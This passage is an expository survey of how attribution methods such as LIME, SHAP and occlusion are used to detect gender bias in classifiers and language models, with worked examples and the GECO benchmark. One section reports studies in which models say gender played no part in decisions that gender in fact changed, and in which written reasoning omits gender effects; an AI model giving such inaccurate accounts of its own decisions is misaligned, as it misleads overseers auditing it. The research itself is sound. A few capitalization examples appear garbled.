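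## What descriptive studies of gendered sentences report

Many researchers apply LIME, SHAP or Integrated Gradients to gendered text and describe where the scores fall, without testing them against anything else. *Beyond the Binary*, by Gupta and colleagues, is an early example. They found only a few previous attempts to measure gender bias with explainability methods.

### Masculine, feminine and neutral templates

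Gupta and colleagues used the seven Equity Evaluation Corpus templates that contain an emotion word and added a gender-neutral version of each sentence. For example, "my husband" and "my wife" became "my spouse", and "he" and "she" became "they". They left out words without a neutral equivalent, such as "aunt" and "uncle". Eight expressions for people, five emotion words and seven templates gave 280 sentences for each gender (male, female and neutral) and each of four emotions, or 3,360 in all. The classifier was a version of XLM-RoBERTa (a multilingual relative of BERT) trained on Twitter posts.

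A sentiment classifier should label sentences about anger, fear or sadness negative and sentences about joy positive. Gupta and colleagues computed the gendered word's LIME score for this correct class and divided it by the probability of the class. They then counted the sentences in which the word had a positive score, meaning that it pushed the output towards the correct class:

| Emotion | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral |
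|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anger | 124 of 280 | 135 of 280 | 184 of 280 |
| Fear | 142 of 280 | 164 of 280 | 198 of 280 |
| Sadness | 128 of 280 | 153 of 280 | 196 of 280 |
| Joy | 140 of 280 | 125 of 280 | 87 of 280 |

The neutral words pushed the output towards "negative" in 66 per cent of the anger sentences, compared with 48 per cent for feminine words and 44 per cent for masculine ones. In the joy sentences, neutral words pushed it towards "positive" only 31 per cent of the time. Gupta and colleagues see this as a bias against people outside the gender binary, who are the most likely to use such terms. Most of the contributions were small, however. Large contributions were most common for neutral words in sentences about sadness, but even these words exceeded 10 per cent of the predicted probability in only 49 of 280 sentences.

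The neutral words also differ from the gendered ones in ways other than gender. "They" is usually plural, "spouse" and "sibling" are more formal than "husband" and "brother", and "child" can suggest a young person. The list of terms even pairs "my brother" with the neutral "my child", and "my son" with "my sibling". A classifier that had learned to associate formal words with complaints could produce the same counts without associating complaints with non-binary people.

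The masculine and feminine counts are much closer. For anger they differ by 4 percentage points, about one standard error for two independent samples of 280 sentences. Gupta and colleagues call the LIME results inconclusive because LIME can give different explanations for the same sentence.

### Spread within a gender and the gap between genders

They then used SHAP, which they considered more stable, and published an average value for each gendered word and emotion. In the anger sentences, "mother" had a value of −0.52 and "father" 0.17. In the joy sentences the signs were reversed, with 0.54 for "mother" and −0.21 for "father". Both results suggest that the model treats "mother" as a positive word and "father" as a mildly negative one.

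Each gender's figure is the average of its published values, with each word counted once. The spread is the highest value in a group minus the lowest.

| Emotion | Masculine average | Feminine average | Neutral average | Masculine minus feminine | Masculine spread | Feminine spread |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anger | 0.03 | −0.13 | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Fear | 0.02 | −0.15 | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
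| Sadness | 0.02 | −0.14 | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Joy | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.09 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

For every emotion, words of the same gender differ far more than the two genders do on average. In the anger sentences, replacing "brother" with "son" raises the word's value by 0.35, more than twice the average gap between masculine and feminine words. Excluding "mother" and "father" reduces that gap from 0.16 to 0.09 for anger and almost eliminates it for joy.

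Comparing each masculine word with its feminine partner gives a somewhat clearer pattern. For anger, the masculine word has the higher value in eight of the nine pairs, all except "boy" and "girl". A paired test gives t = 2.29, just short of the 2.31 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. The masculine word is also higher in the same eight pairs for fear and sadness, but these results add little independent evidence because the people, the templates and the predicted class are the same. For joy, the masculine word is higher in four pairs and the feminine word in five. There may be a modest gender difference in the negative sentences, but nine word pairs are too few to establish it.

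LIME and SHAP also disagree about the direction of the gender difference. The LIME counts show feminine words pushing the output towards "negative" more often than masculine words do in the anger, fear and sadness sentences. The SHAP averages show feminine words pushing the output away from "negative" and masculine words pushing it slightly towards "negative". The results for joy also conflict. Counting words instead of averaging their SHAP values doesn't remove the conflict, since only two of the nine feminine words have a positive value for anger, compared with five of the nine masculine words. An auditor could therefore report a bias against women or against men, depending on whether they used LIME or SHAP.

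### Agreement between LIME and SHAP

Gupta and colleagues checked how often the two methods gave a word the same sign:

| Emotion | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anger | 89% | 44% | 44% |
| Joy | 56% | 67% | 67% |
| Fear | 67% | 44% | 44% |
| Sadness | 78% | 44% | 67% |

Each group has nine words, so each word accounts for 11 percentage points. Agreement averages 72 per cent for masculine words, 56 per cent for neutral ones and exactly 50 per cent for feminine ones, the rate expected from two sets of coin tosses.

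They regarded a word as likely to be biased if SHAP and LIME agreed on its sign for all four emotions. "Man", "boy", "father", "son", "girl" and "wife" met this criterion. "Mother" has the largest SHAP values of any word in the study, but it did not meet the criterion because LIME gave it the opposite sign for every emotion.

Better agreement would not have settled the matter either, because both methods explain the same model using altered copies of the same sentences. *Ben-Misandry* (2026), which presents a classifier for anti-male hate in Bengali, acknowledges a related limit. SHAP and LIME picked out the same top words, but GPT-4.1 had generated the comments, so the classifier may have learned the generator's habits, such as its frequent use of *kastodi* (custody). The two methods would then agree on such words whether or not they indicate hate in real comments.

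An attribution method may also work better on sentences about one gender. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) found such differences in explanation quality even for models trained on unbiased data. A difference between the average scores of "he" and "she" could then come partly from the method.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model uses information from the gendered words, although the pattern varies widely. Their scores don't show what would happen if "mother" were changed to "father". Score gaps would have shown this directly, but the study doesn't report any. They left a comparison with more traditional measures of bias to later work.

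### Posts about women in STEM

*Integrating Explainability for Sentiment Interpretation, Misclassification, and Bias Detection*, a January 2026 preprint, reports differences in output. The researchers collected more than 140,000 English posts from X (formerly Twitter) about women in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They labelled the posts automatically, using hand-labelled examples and existing sentiment models, and chose the best of several classifiers. According to SHAP and Integrated Gradients, celebratory hashtags, negation and emotional words were important in both correct and incorrect predictions.

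The researchers then compared pairs of short gendered phrases, such as "Women in STEM" and "Men in STEM". The classifier gave the two versions systematically different sentiment scores, and the attribution scores also differed. The researchers interpret these differences as learned gender bias.

Both methods satisfy completeness, so the differing attribution scores are not evidence of bias beyond the score gap. In a phrase as short as "Women in STEM", they show only how the methods divide that gap among a few words.

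The gap could also come from the subject of the posts. "Women in STEM" is a familiar phrase and the name of a cause, whereas people have less reason to write "Men in STEM" except to draw a contrast. Fouad and Alkooheji (2023), in *Sentiment analysis for women in STEM*, analysed more than 250,000 tweets and found generally positive attitudes. A classifier trained on such posts could learn that the whole phrase usually appears in celebrations, without treating women more favourably in other sentences. It could also have inherited a gender difference from the sentiment models that helped label the posts. Testing gendered pairs on unrelated subjects would help distinguish a general gender bias from a reaction to this one phrase.

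### Gendered words that matter to the task

A high score for a gendered word is easiest to criticise when gender should make no difference, as in "She was furious", and harder to criticise when the text is about gender. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) applies a token-scoring method to the question "What is the meaning of life?" and to versions that ask for men's or women's perspective. GPT-3.5 tended to give "women" more weight than "men", Claude 3.5 treated the two words more evenly, and the results for Llama 3.1 varied more. The paper suggests that a disproportionate score for a gender term points to an association that could bias the model. But a model has to take the word "women" into account to answer a question about women's perspective, and one question in three versions can't show whether the imbalance is typical.

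Sexism detection raises the same difficulty for classifiers. "Women can't drive" is sexist because of whom it describes, and a classifier that ignored "women" could not distinguish it from "Toddlers can't drive". Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, fine-tuned a multilingual BERT model on English and Spanish tweets that people had labelled sexist or not sexist. It was right about 77 per cent of the English test tweets and 79 per cent of the Spanish ones. They then ranked tokens by their average absolute SHAP value in the sexist tweets that the model had classified correctly. The lists of the top 50 tokens in each language include these pairs:

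| Feminine word | Score | Masculine word | Score |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| women | 0.39 | men | 0.14 |
| girls | 0.36 | boys | 0.09 |
| wife | 0.08 | husband | 0.07 |
| female | 0.07 | male | 0.07 |
| mujer (woman) | 0.32 | hombre (man) | 0.30 |
| femenino (feminine) | 0.23 | masculino (masculine) | 0.40 |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the model relies on content related to sexism. The list broadly supports this, since many of its top words concern gender or sex. It is much weaker evidence about how the model treats women and men. In English, "women" scores nearly three times as high as "men", but in Spanish the words for "woman" and "man" score almost the same, and "masculino" scores well above "femenino".

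Capitalization can affect a word's score as much as gender does. "Women" scores 0.12 and "women" 0.39, a larger difference than that between "women" and "men". "Wife" scores 0.29, almost four times as much as "wife". The word fragment "nar" has the highest score in the Spanish list (0.58), and "scholar" ranks just above "woman" in the English list. The ranking ignores how many tweets each average is based on, so a few tweets can put an unimportant token near the top.

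In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), researchers removed explicit references to gender from the letters, trained three models to predict the applicant's gender from the remaining text, and used SHAP to find the words that revealed it. To reduce noise, they considered only tokens that appeared at least 20 times.

The absolute values in the sexism study also hide the direction of each contribution. The ranking includes only sexist tweets that the model classified correctly, so it leaves out any harmless tweets that the model wrongly flagged because they mentioned women. A model that detects sexist claims could therefore produce a similar list to one that reacts to any mention of women.

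Mohammadi and colleagues highlighted the top-ranked tokens from their lists in prompts to larger language models. Accuracy on English tweets rose from 50 to 59 per cent for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, but fell from 76 to 73 per cent for GPT-4o. Llama's improvement suggests that some of the highlighted words help to identify sexism. It doesn't show that BERT used them as their scores imply, because a word can help one model whatever its role in another.

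*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* compared classifiers trained on different collections of abusive and hateful posts, and its results show that average scores over hateful texts can mislead. Words for women had very similar average LIME scores in two of the classifiers, although every other measure in the study showed significant differences between them. Another classifier often flagged neutral or supportive mentions of Muslims as hateful, but its average LIME score for words referring to Muslims was slightly negative, so an auditor who relied on that average would have missed the problem.

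*Explainable AI Discloses Gender Bias in Sexism Detection Algorithm* (2025) combines LIME with a gender swap. The researchers wrote 20 sexist sentences about women, such as "women aren't good drivers", and replaced "women" with "men". Their RoBERTa classifier flagged all 20 original sentences but only one of the swapped ones. This result doesn't depend on LIME, and it is strong evidence that the word affects the classifier's decision, at least in simple sentences of this kind.

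The researchers call the result gender bias and attribute it to training data with too few examples about men. The labels may also have contributed. The categories of sexism in the training data include support for "systemic discrimination against women as a group" and for the mistreatment of individual women, but there are no equivalent categories for men. If "sexist" in practice meant "sexist towards women", the classifier reproduced the definition it had learned. Whether this is a fault depends on what a moderation service is meant to catch.

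In one of the sentences, an insult, LIME gave "women" a score of 0.40, the highest of any word. Replacing "women" with "men" lowered the predicted probability of sexism from 0.98 to 0.00, more than twice the drop that score would suggest. LIME estimates the effect of removing "women", and the classifier may still label the sentence sexist when the word is missing, though it does not when "men" takes its place.

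## Do the scores predict what a swap does?

LIME's score for "women" in one insult greatly understated the effect of replacing the word, but one example can't show whether attribution scores are usually poor predictors of a swap's effect. Wang and colleagues tested this on thousands of online comments in a study first posted in September 2025. They scored the words of each comment, swapped the social group it mentioned, and checked whether high scores for the group words went with large changes in the output.

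### Individual unfairness and fairness correlation

The comments came from Civil Comments and Jigsaw, two public collections in which each comment is labeled toxic or non-toxic. Wang and colleagues kept comments that mention only one of the groups in a comparison, such as women but not men. They left out insulting names for the groups, because a slur is a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic. Their gender vocabulary had 222 words for each gender. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on such comments and prompted three general-purpose models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

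They call the effect of a swap individual unfairness. For a text x with the predicted class ŷ, the formula is

IU(x) = | f_ŷ(x) − average of f_ŷ(x′) over the swapped copies x′ |

where f_ŷ is the probability of that class. With two genders there is only one swapped copy, so individual unfairness is the absolute score gap. The name sounds like a verdict, but the number only measures how far the output moves, and no cutoff separates biased predictions from unbiased ones.

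The test's other measure, sensitive-token reliance, is the score of the group word with the largest absolute score. It is computed from the original comment alone. Wang and colleagues calculate Pearson's correlation between reliance and individual unfairness separately for each combination of group and predicted class, which gives four correlations for gender. The fairness correlation is the average of the absolute values. For example, correlations of 0.5, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2 give a fairness correlation of 0.35.

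Because of the absolute values, even a useless method has an average score above zero. For two unrelated quantities measured on n comments, the absolute correlation is typically about 0.8/√n, or 0.08 for 100 comments. A fairness correlation of a few hundredths is therefore not evidence of a relationship.

This design uses attribution scores from the original comment only. If it compared them with scores from the swapped comment, methods with completeness would pass automatically, since their attribution differences always add up to the score gap. A score from the original comment alone need not match the gap. Masking "she" in "She was furious" lowers the toy logit by 1.5, which equals the score gap, but only because "he" adds nothing to the logit. If the classifier treated "he" exactly like "she", the occlusion score would still be 1.5 and the gap would be 0. Reliance can predict the effect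 of a swap only where removing a word does roughly the same as replacing it, so the result of this test isn't known in advance.

### The size of the gender effect

Average individual unfairness, in percentage points, differed greatly between the two kinds of model:

| Model | Gender, Civil Comments | Race, Civil Comments | Gender, Jigsaw | Race, Jigsaw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 0.66 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 2.02 |
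| RoBERTa | 0.60 | 2.56 | 0.30 | 2.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.94 | 2.13 | 3.00 | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.41 | 2.55 | 2.31 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.40 | 3.27 | 3.47 | 3.31 |

In the fine-tuned models, swapping gender had far less effect than swapping race. In the prompted models, the two effects were similar, though gender had the larger effect in Llama. For BERT, detecting gender bias therefore mostly meant distinguishing changes of a fraction of a percentage point from even smaller ones. A high correlation is possible with changes this small, but it wouldn't show that gender matters much to the classifier.

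### Which methods detected the effects

Wang and colleagues compared 16 variants of attribution methods. Four gradient-based methods appeared twice, once with the mean of the scores within each embedding and once with their L2 norm. Occlusion also appeared twice, with and without its sign. The table shows fairness correlations for a selection of the variants on the race comments, for which exact figures are available:

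| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Occlusion, absolute values | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Input times gradient, L2 norm | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Input times gradient, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 |
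| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Occlusion did best for BERT, and the L2 norms did best for Qwen3-4B. Wang and colleagues report the same general pattern for gender and religion, and the correlations of the best methods were mostly statistically significant. But for Qwen3-4B, even the best correlation, 0.32, accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in individual unfairness.

Two further tests checked how widely the result applies. The first used only five pronouns ("he", "his", "him", "she" and "her") to compute reliance but still swapped the full gender vocabulary. Detection was almost as good, so an auditor may not need a complete list of gendered words. The second used 1,000 tweets and a sentiment task, and again found high correlations for occlusion and the L2 norms. The tweets are described as being about gender in the account of the test but about race in the caption of its results,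 so the test is uncertain support for a claim about gender.

The mean-based variants did poorly even though the mean keeps the direction of a contribution, which the L2 norm discards. Wang and colleagues suggest that the mean is useful only if a method gets the direction right, which is difficult. Their measure also favours scores without a sign. Suppose "she" scores −0.5, 0 and 0.5 in three comments whose absolute gaps are 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The signed scores have a correlation of 0 with the gaps, but their absolute values have a correlation of 1.

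Occlusion is the only method with results for both signed and unsigned scores, so it can be used to judge how much this matters. Dropping the sign raised its correlation only from 0.62 to 0.66 for BERT and made almost no difference for Qwen3-4B. The advantage that the measure gives unsigned scores therefore can't explain much of the gap between 0.06 and 0.50 for plain gradients. Noisy directions are a more likely cause, as Wang and colleagues suppose.

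### Reliance or uncertainty

A correlation between reliance and the effect of a swap could also arise even if a classifier relies on gender equally in every comment. Suppose "she" adds 0.2 to the logit for "toxic" in every comment and "he" adds nothing. If the rest of a comment has a logit of 0, the swap changes the probability by 5 percentage points. If the rest has a logit of 4, the swap changes it by only 0.3 points, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there.

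If the attribution scores are computed on probabilities, as individual unfairness is, the gradient for "she" also shrinks as the sigmoid flattens. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at a logit of 0 and 0.018 at a logit of 4. Reliance and unfairness would then rise and fall together almost perfectly, even though "she" contributes exactly the same amount to the logit each time. The gradient for an ungendered word would follow the same pattern. A high score would therefore indicate that the classifier is undecided, and an undecided classifier's probabilities shift more in response to almost any change in the input.

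The published correlations don't separate this from reliance on the group word itself. Correlating individual unfairness with the classifier's uncertainty, or with the scores of unrelated words, would help separate the two. The distinction hardly matters for listing the predictions that a swap would change, but it matters a great deal for concluding that the classifier used "she" in those comments and ignored it in the others.

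### Faithfulness as a guide to the method

Wang and colleagues found no clear link between an attribution method's faithfulness and its fairness correlation. They measured faithfulness by masking either the highest-scoring tokens or all the others and recording the change in the prediction. For BERT, the most faithful method was DecompX, which follows each token's contribution through the layers, but its fairness correlation was only 0.40. Attention weights were much less faithful but had a fairness correlation of 0.62.

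The conclusion is firmer for BERT than for Qwen3-4B. Across the 15 variants, the rank correlation between comprehensiveness, a faithfulness measure that masks the top tokens, and fairness correlation is about −0.04 for BERT but 0.56 for Qwen3-4B. With the second faithfulness measure, it is about 0.2 for both models. Even so, you could not have picked the best method for BERT from its faithfulness results.

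Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatch. The faithfulness tests depend on the scores of all the tokens, whereas reliance depends on the score of only one. The tests also measure the effect of masking a token, while individual unfairness measures the effect of replacing it with a term for another group.

### Choosing between models

The scores were less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of each fine-tuned model (the ordinary one and six with some form of bias reduction) and four ways of prompting each general-purpose model. They ranked these options by average absolute reliance on a small validation set, which had 500 comments for gender on Civil Comments, and, as a benchmark, by average individual unfairness on the same comments. They then checked both rankings against individual unfairness on the test comments.

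No attribution method consistently matched the benchmark. For the prompted models, measuring the swaps directly produced a perfect ranking. Some methods did well in particular cases, such as occlusion for gender in Qwen3-4B, but a developer wouldn't know beforehand whether a method would do well in their case. Neither the attribution methods nor direct measurement could predict which version would have the smallest differences in accuracy or error rates between groups.

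Wang and colleagues suggest that bias reduction changes a model's attribution scores as well as its behaviour, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. Because correlation ignores scale, a method's scores can track the gaps within each model and still fail to show which model has smaller gaps. Suppose model A gives reliance scores of 1 and 2 to comments with gaps of 1 and 2 percentage points, and model B gives 10 and 20 to comments with gaps of 0.5 and 1. The correlation is perfect within each model, but B's average reliance score is ten times A's even though its average gap is half as large.

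Computing time is another reason not to use the scores here. On Qwen3-4B, occlusion took about 4.2 seconds per comment and plain gradients took 0.24 seconds. Measuring individual unfairness for gender takes one extra run of the model per comment and directly measures what the scores only estimate. Attribution scores are more attractive where a clean swap is hard to write, for instance in a language with gendered verbs, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this case.

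### Training against reliance on group words

Developers can also use attribution scores during training, by penalising a model whenever group words receive large ones. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, did this with Integrated Gradients. Their training objective was

L = L_task + λ · Σ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

L_task is the usual loss for wrong predictions, aᵢ is the attribution score of a selected word, tᵢ is its target score, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes differences between aᵢ and tᵢ. For identity words such as "gay" and "lesbian", they set tᵢ to 0.

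They trained a small neural network to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Without the penalty, it gave "I am gay" a toxicity of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. With the penalty, the two sentences scored 0.141 and 0.144, and accuracy on ordinary comments rose from 95.5 to 95.8 per cent. A simpler method, replacing every identity word with the same special token, removed all differences between identities but lowered accuracy to 93.9 per cent. However, the penalty lengthened training from one minute to thirty.

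Liu and Avci checked the outputs as well as the scores, which was necessary because a score of zero doesn't guarantee that a swap has no effect. Consider a toy classifier with the logit

2·furious − 0.5·she + 1·she·furious

With a masked baseline, Integrated Gradients gives "she" a score of −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 in "She was furious". The penalty for this sentence would be zero, even though its logit is 2.5, compared with 2 for "He was furious". But the penalty would apply to the −0.5 that "she" receives in "She was here", so training on varied sentences should make this failure less likely.

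Wang and colleagues penalised average reliance in a similar way, using several attribution methods. They chose the penalty's strength by its effect on both accuracy and fairness in the validation comments. They believe this is why their results were better than those of a 2020 study by Dimanov and colleagues, which had tuned the penalty for accuracy alone. For gender, the penalties considerably reduced the differences between comments about women and comments about men in accuracy and in missed toxic comments. Accuracy fell little or not at all.

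The effect on the gender swaps themselves is harder to judge. Figures from a later comparison imply that BERT's average gender effect was 0.66 points without a penalty on input times gradient, and 0.55 or 0.64 with one, depending on the version. But when the training data was balanced between groups instead, the average effect was 0.42 in the main results and 0.60 in this comparison, so differences of a tenth of a point may come from variation between training runs. The evidence is stronger for race, where the better of the two penalties reduced the effect from more than 3 points to about 1.5.

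Combining that penalty with training on swapped copies of the comments reduced the average gender effect to 0.001 points. Wang and colleagues describe these combined experiments as preliminary and give no accuracy for them. Accuracy matters here because a classifier that gave every comment the same probability would have an average effect of zero.

Penalizing attribution scores in training could also lower the scores without removing the bias. Wang and colleagues tested this on BERT models trained to reduce racial bias. Occlusion and most of the L2-based methods still detected the remaining effects about as well as before. Attention-based scores became much less informative, especially when the penalty had been on attention. An auditor should therefore be wary of checking a model with the same kind of score that its developers penalized in training. These models weren't designed to deceive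 anyone, so the results give little assurance that the scores would reveal bias that a developer had tried to hide.

### Less reliance and fairer outcomes

Unequal treatment can also mean that a classifier makes more mistakes about one group, which a swap doesn't measure. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, studied such mistakes in classifiers that assign short biographies to five medical occupations. In one experiment, they filtered the training data so that all nurses and psychologists were women and all surgeons, dentists and physicians were men. The ordinary classifier misclassified every male nurse. Relevance propagation gave "she" and "her" positive scores for female nurses and "he" a negative score for male ones, so in this extreme case the attribution scores identified the actual cause. Replacing gendered words and names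 with neutral ones raised the F1 score for male nurses from 0 to 61.5 out of 100.

On the original data, where the imbalance was milder, the same replacement increased the difference in F1 between biographies of men and women from 2.0 to 4.2 points. It still removed much of the information about gender, since the accuracy of a second classifier used to predict gender from the model's internal representation fell from 93 to 65 per cent. Making a classifier less able to use gender doesn't necessarily make it equally accurate for women and men, and a low score for "she" is evidence only about how much the classifier uses gender.

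Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and explainability are independent. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Brandl and colleagues compared whole models and defined explainability by how well the top-scoring words supported the prediction and matched the words people had marked. They didn't test whether a high score for a gendered word predicts the effect of swapping it.

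In a similarly designed study, *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (October 2026), El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag trained a legal version of BERT to predict which human rights a case concerned. They added a penalty meant to counter stereotypes about warmth and competence. Over five training runs, the gender disparity in predictions barely changed (0.149 before and 0.156 after), but SHAP's top-scoring words became worse at reproducing the predictions in every run. Randomly re-pairing the words in the penalty had the same effect, so the change in the scores did not depend on the stereotypes.

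El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that researchers must measure fairness directly. Their result supports this in one respect, since it shows that the quality of attribution scores can change while a disparity stays the same. But it provides little evidence about gender swaps, because they divided 1,000 judgments by whether the text contained any of 40 gender keywords. The resulting groups of 931 and 69 cases could differ in many other ways.

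### Asking a language model

A language model can answer questions about its own decisions, which might make attribution scores unnecessary. Wang and colleagues tested this on 4,000 predictions that Qwen3-4B had made about comments mentioning race. They asked Qwen3-4B and a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, whether stereotypes or biases had influenced Qwen3-4B's predictions. They also asked each model to name the words that had mattered most, and flagged a prediction if the list included a racial term. For comparison, they flagged the half of the predictions with the highest gradient scores for racial terms.

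| Basis for flagging a prediction | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B says bias played a part | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B says bias played a part | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B lists a racial term among five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| Gradient score (L2 norm) in the top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

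Qwen3-4B was misleading when it flagged its own predictions as biased, because a gender swap hardly affected them. GPT-OSS-120B did better but flagged only a tenth of the predictions. The half of the predictions with the highest gradient scores accounted for 98 per cent of the individual unfairness.

The separation is impressive, but uncertainty could again explain part of it, since a confident prediction has both small gradients and a small gap. Sorting the predictions by confidence alone would have been a more demanding comparison than asking a model. Asking about stereotypes also tests something different from a swap, because a model could correctly say that it didn't rely on a stereotype and still give a slightly different probability when the race changes.

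*Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (Liu, Yu and Liu, June 2026) asked about gender more directly. The study used Chinese-language dilemmas in which two people, one labelled male and the other female, propose opposite decisions. Each dilemma was also run with the labels reversed and everything else unchanged. Each of seven models had to choose a decision and state whether gender had influenced the choice. Reversing the labels changed the decision in 8.1 per cent of cases on average. In 69 to 99 per cent of those changes, depending on the model, the model chose the woman's proposal both times, so the changes weren't just random instability.

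GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Max answered "no influence" for at least one of the two versions every time their decision changed. The two Llama models did so in only 5 and 7 per cent of such cases, but their self-reports weren't necessarily more accurate, because they answered "indirect influence" about nine times out of ten. A model that always gave that answer would never answer "no influence", whether or not gender had changed its decision. Self-reports are informative only if they differ between decisions that gender changed and decisions that it didn't.

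The question itself could have made the models more sensitive to gender. Liu and colleagues checked this by asking Qwen3-Max only for a decision. The share of decisions that changed rose from 5.6 to 7.4 per cent, so the question hadn't caused the effect in that model.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, create a problem for both approaches. Wang and colleagues excluded them because the attribution scores went mainly to the intermediate text rather than the comment. The word "she" could then get a low score even if it affected the answer by changing the intermediate text.

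Reading a model's reasoning isn't a reliable substitute. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models write out their reasoning and decide whether to interview job applicants, using 1,336 pairs of a résumé and a job description. They varied gender through pronouns, first names or explicit labels. In five of the models, they found gender effects of 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points, all in favour of women, with gender cited as a justification in at most 30 per cent of the decisions that changed. They reported no hidden gender effect for the other two models, Gemma 3 12B and Grok 4.1 Fast. In several tests, this was because gender was cited too often in the reasoning for an effect to count as hidden.

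Models are also poor at working out what they would have decided without knowing someone's gender. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 on 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Including race and gender, rather than leaving them out, moved the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits by an average of 1.34 for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.85 for GPT-4.1.

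Christian and Mazor then asked the models to answer as if they didn't know the person's race and gender. The answers moved further from the blinded ones, to average distances of 5.46 and 9.24 logits. Part of this came from a general shift towards "yes", and the request reduced some of the systematic differences between groups. But it didn't recover the decisions the models made when the information was absent, which Christian and Mazor could get by sending the text without it.

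## Tests on data where the right words are known

On ordinary text, nobody knows how much each word contributed to a classifier's output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) points out that a poor test result could therefore mean either that the attribution scores are wrong or that the test may fail to identify correct ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by building data for which they know the answer in advance.

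To test gender, researchers take sentences that are identical except for their gendered words and train a classifier to predict the gender. Every other word appears equally often under each label, so only the gendered words help predict the label. A good attribution method should therefore give most of the score to those words.

### The GECO sentences

Wilming, Dox and colleagues (2026), in *GECOBench*, present a dataset of this kind, called GECO, and a benchmark based on it. The sentences come from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular classic books. In an earlier version of *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) explain that a program first selected sentences of at most 30 tokens with a human subject. Four annotators then rewrote them by hand, because GPT-4 had been inconsistent at identifying names and gendered words. The result was 1,610 sentences, each in a female, a male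 and a non-binary form. GECO has two variants, which differ in how many words change:

| Form | Only words for the subject change | All gendered words change |
|---|---|---|
| Female | She touches the heart of her aunt. | She touches the heart of her aunt. |
| Male | He touches the heart of his aunt. | He touches the heart of his uncle. |
| Non-binary | They touch the heart of their aunt. | They touch the heart of their parent's sibling. |

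The subject-only variant is harder because the classifier has to work out whom each gendered word refers to. The verb also changes in the non-binary form, from "touches" to "touch", so a classifier could recognise this form without using the pronoun. The data files described in the 2024 version avoid this problem because they contain only female and male forms.

The benchmark's measure of correctness is mass accuracy, the share of the total score that falls on the right words:

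mass accuracy = Σ sⱼ · hⱼ

Here sⱼ is the score of word j, rescaled so that the scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and hⱼ is 1 for the words that the annotators changed and 0 for the others. Suppose a method gives "he" 0.5, "his" 0.2, "aunt" 0.2 and "heart" 0.1 in "He touches the heart of his aunt". In the subject-only variant, the mass accuracy is 0.7. A method that gave the whole score to "he" would get 1, although it missed "his". Wilming and colleagues chose a measure that allows this because a classifier may need only one of the two words. The rescaling discards the sign, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a method gets the direction of a contribution right.

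### Correct for the data or correct for the model

"The right words" can mean the words that determine the label in the data or the words that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the correct rule (*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, 2026). Mass accuracy uses the first meaning, and faithfulness concerns the second.

A classifier can label every sentence in GECO correctly and still use words other than the gendered ones. Suppose the logit for "female" is 5 for "she" or −5 for "he", plus 1 if the sentence contains "kitchen". "She is in the kitchen" gets 6 and "He is in the kitchen" gets −4, so both labels are correct. Faithful scores for the first sentence are 5 for "she" and 1 for "kitchen", which gives a mass accuracy of 0.83. A method that gave "kitchen" a score of 0 would get a mass accuracy of 1, even though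 it had failed to show that the classifier uses the stereotype.

In the subject-only variant, the sentence "He takes her to a hospital" keeps "her" in both forms, so the word carries no information about the label. But a classifier that counted feminine and masculine words would find one of each, so to get the label right it has to recognise "her" as the object and discount it. Mass accuracy counts any score on "her" as an error, even if the classifier depends on the word in this way. Wilming and colleagues suggest that such words, known as suppressor variables, may be one reason attribution methods fall short on their benchmark.

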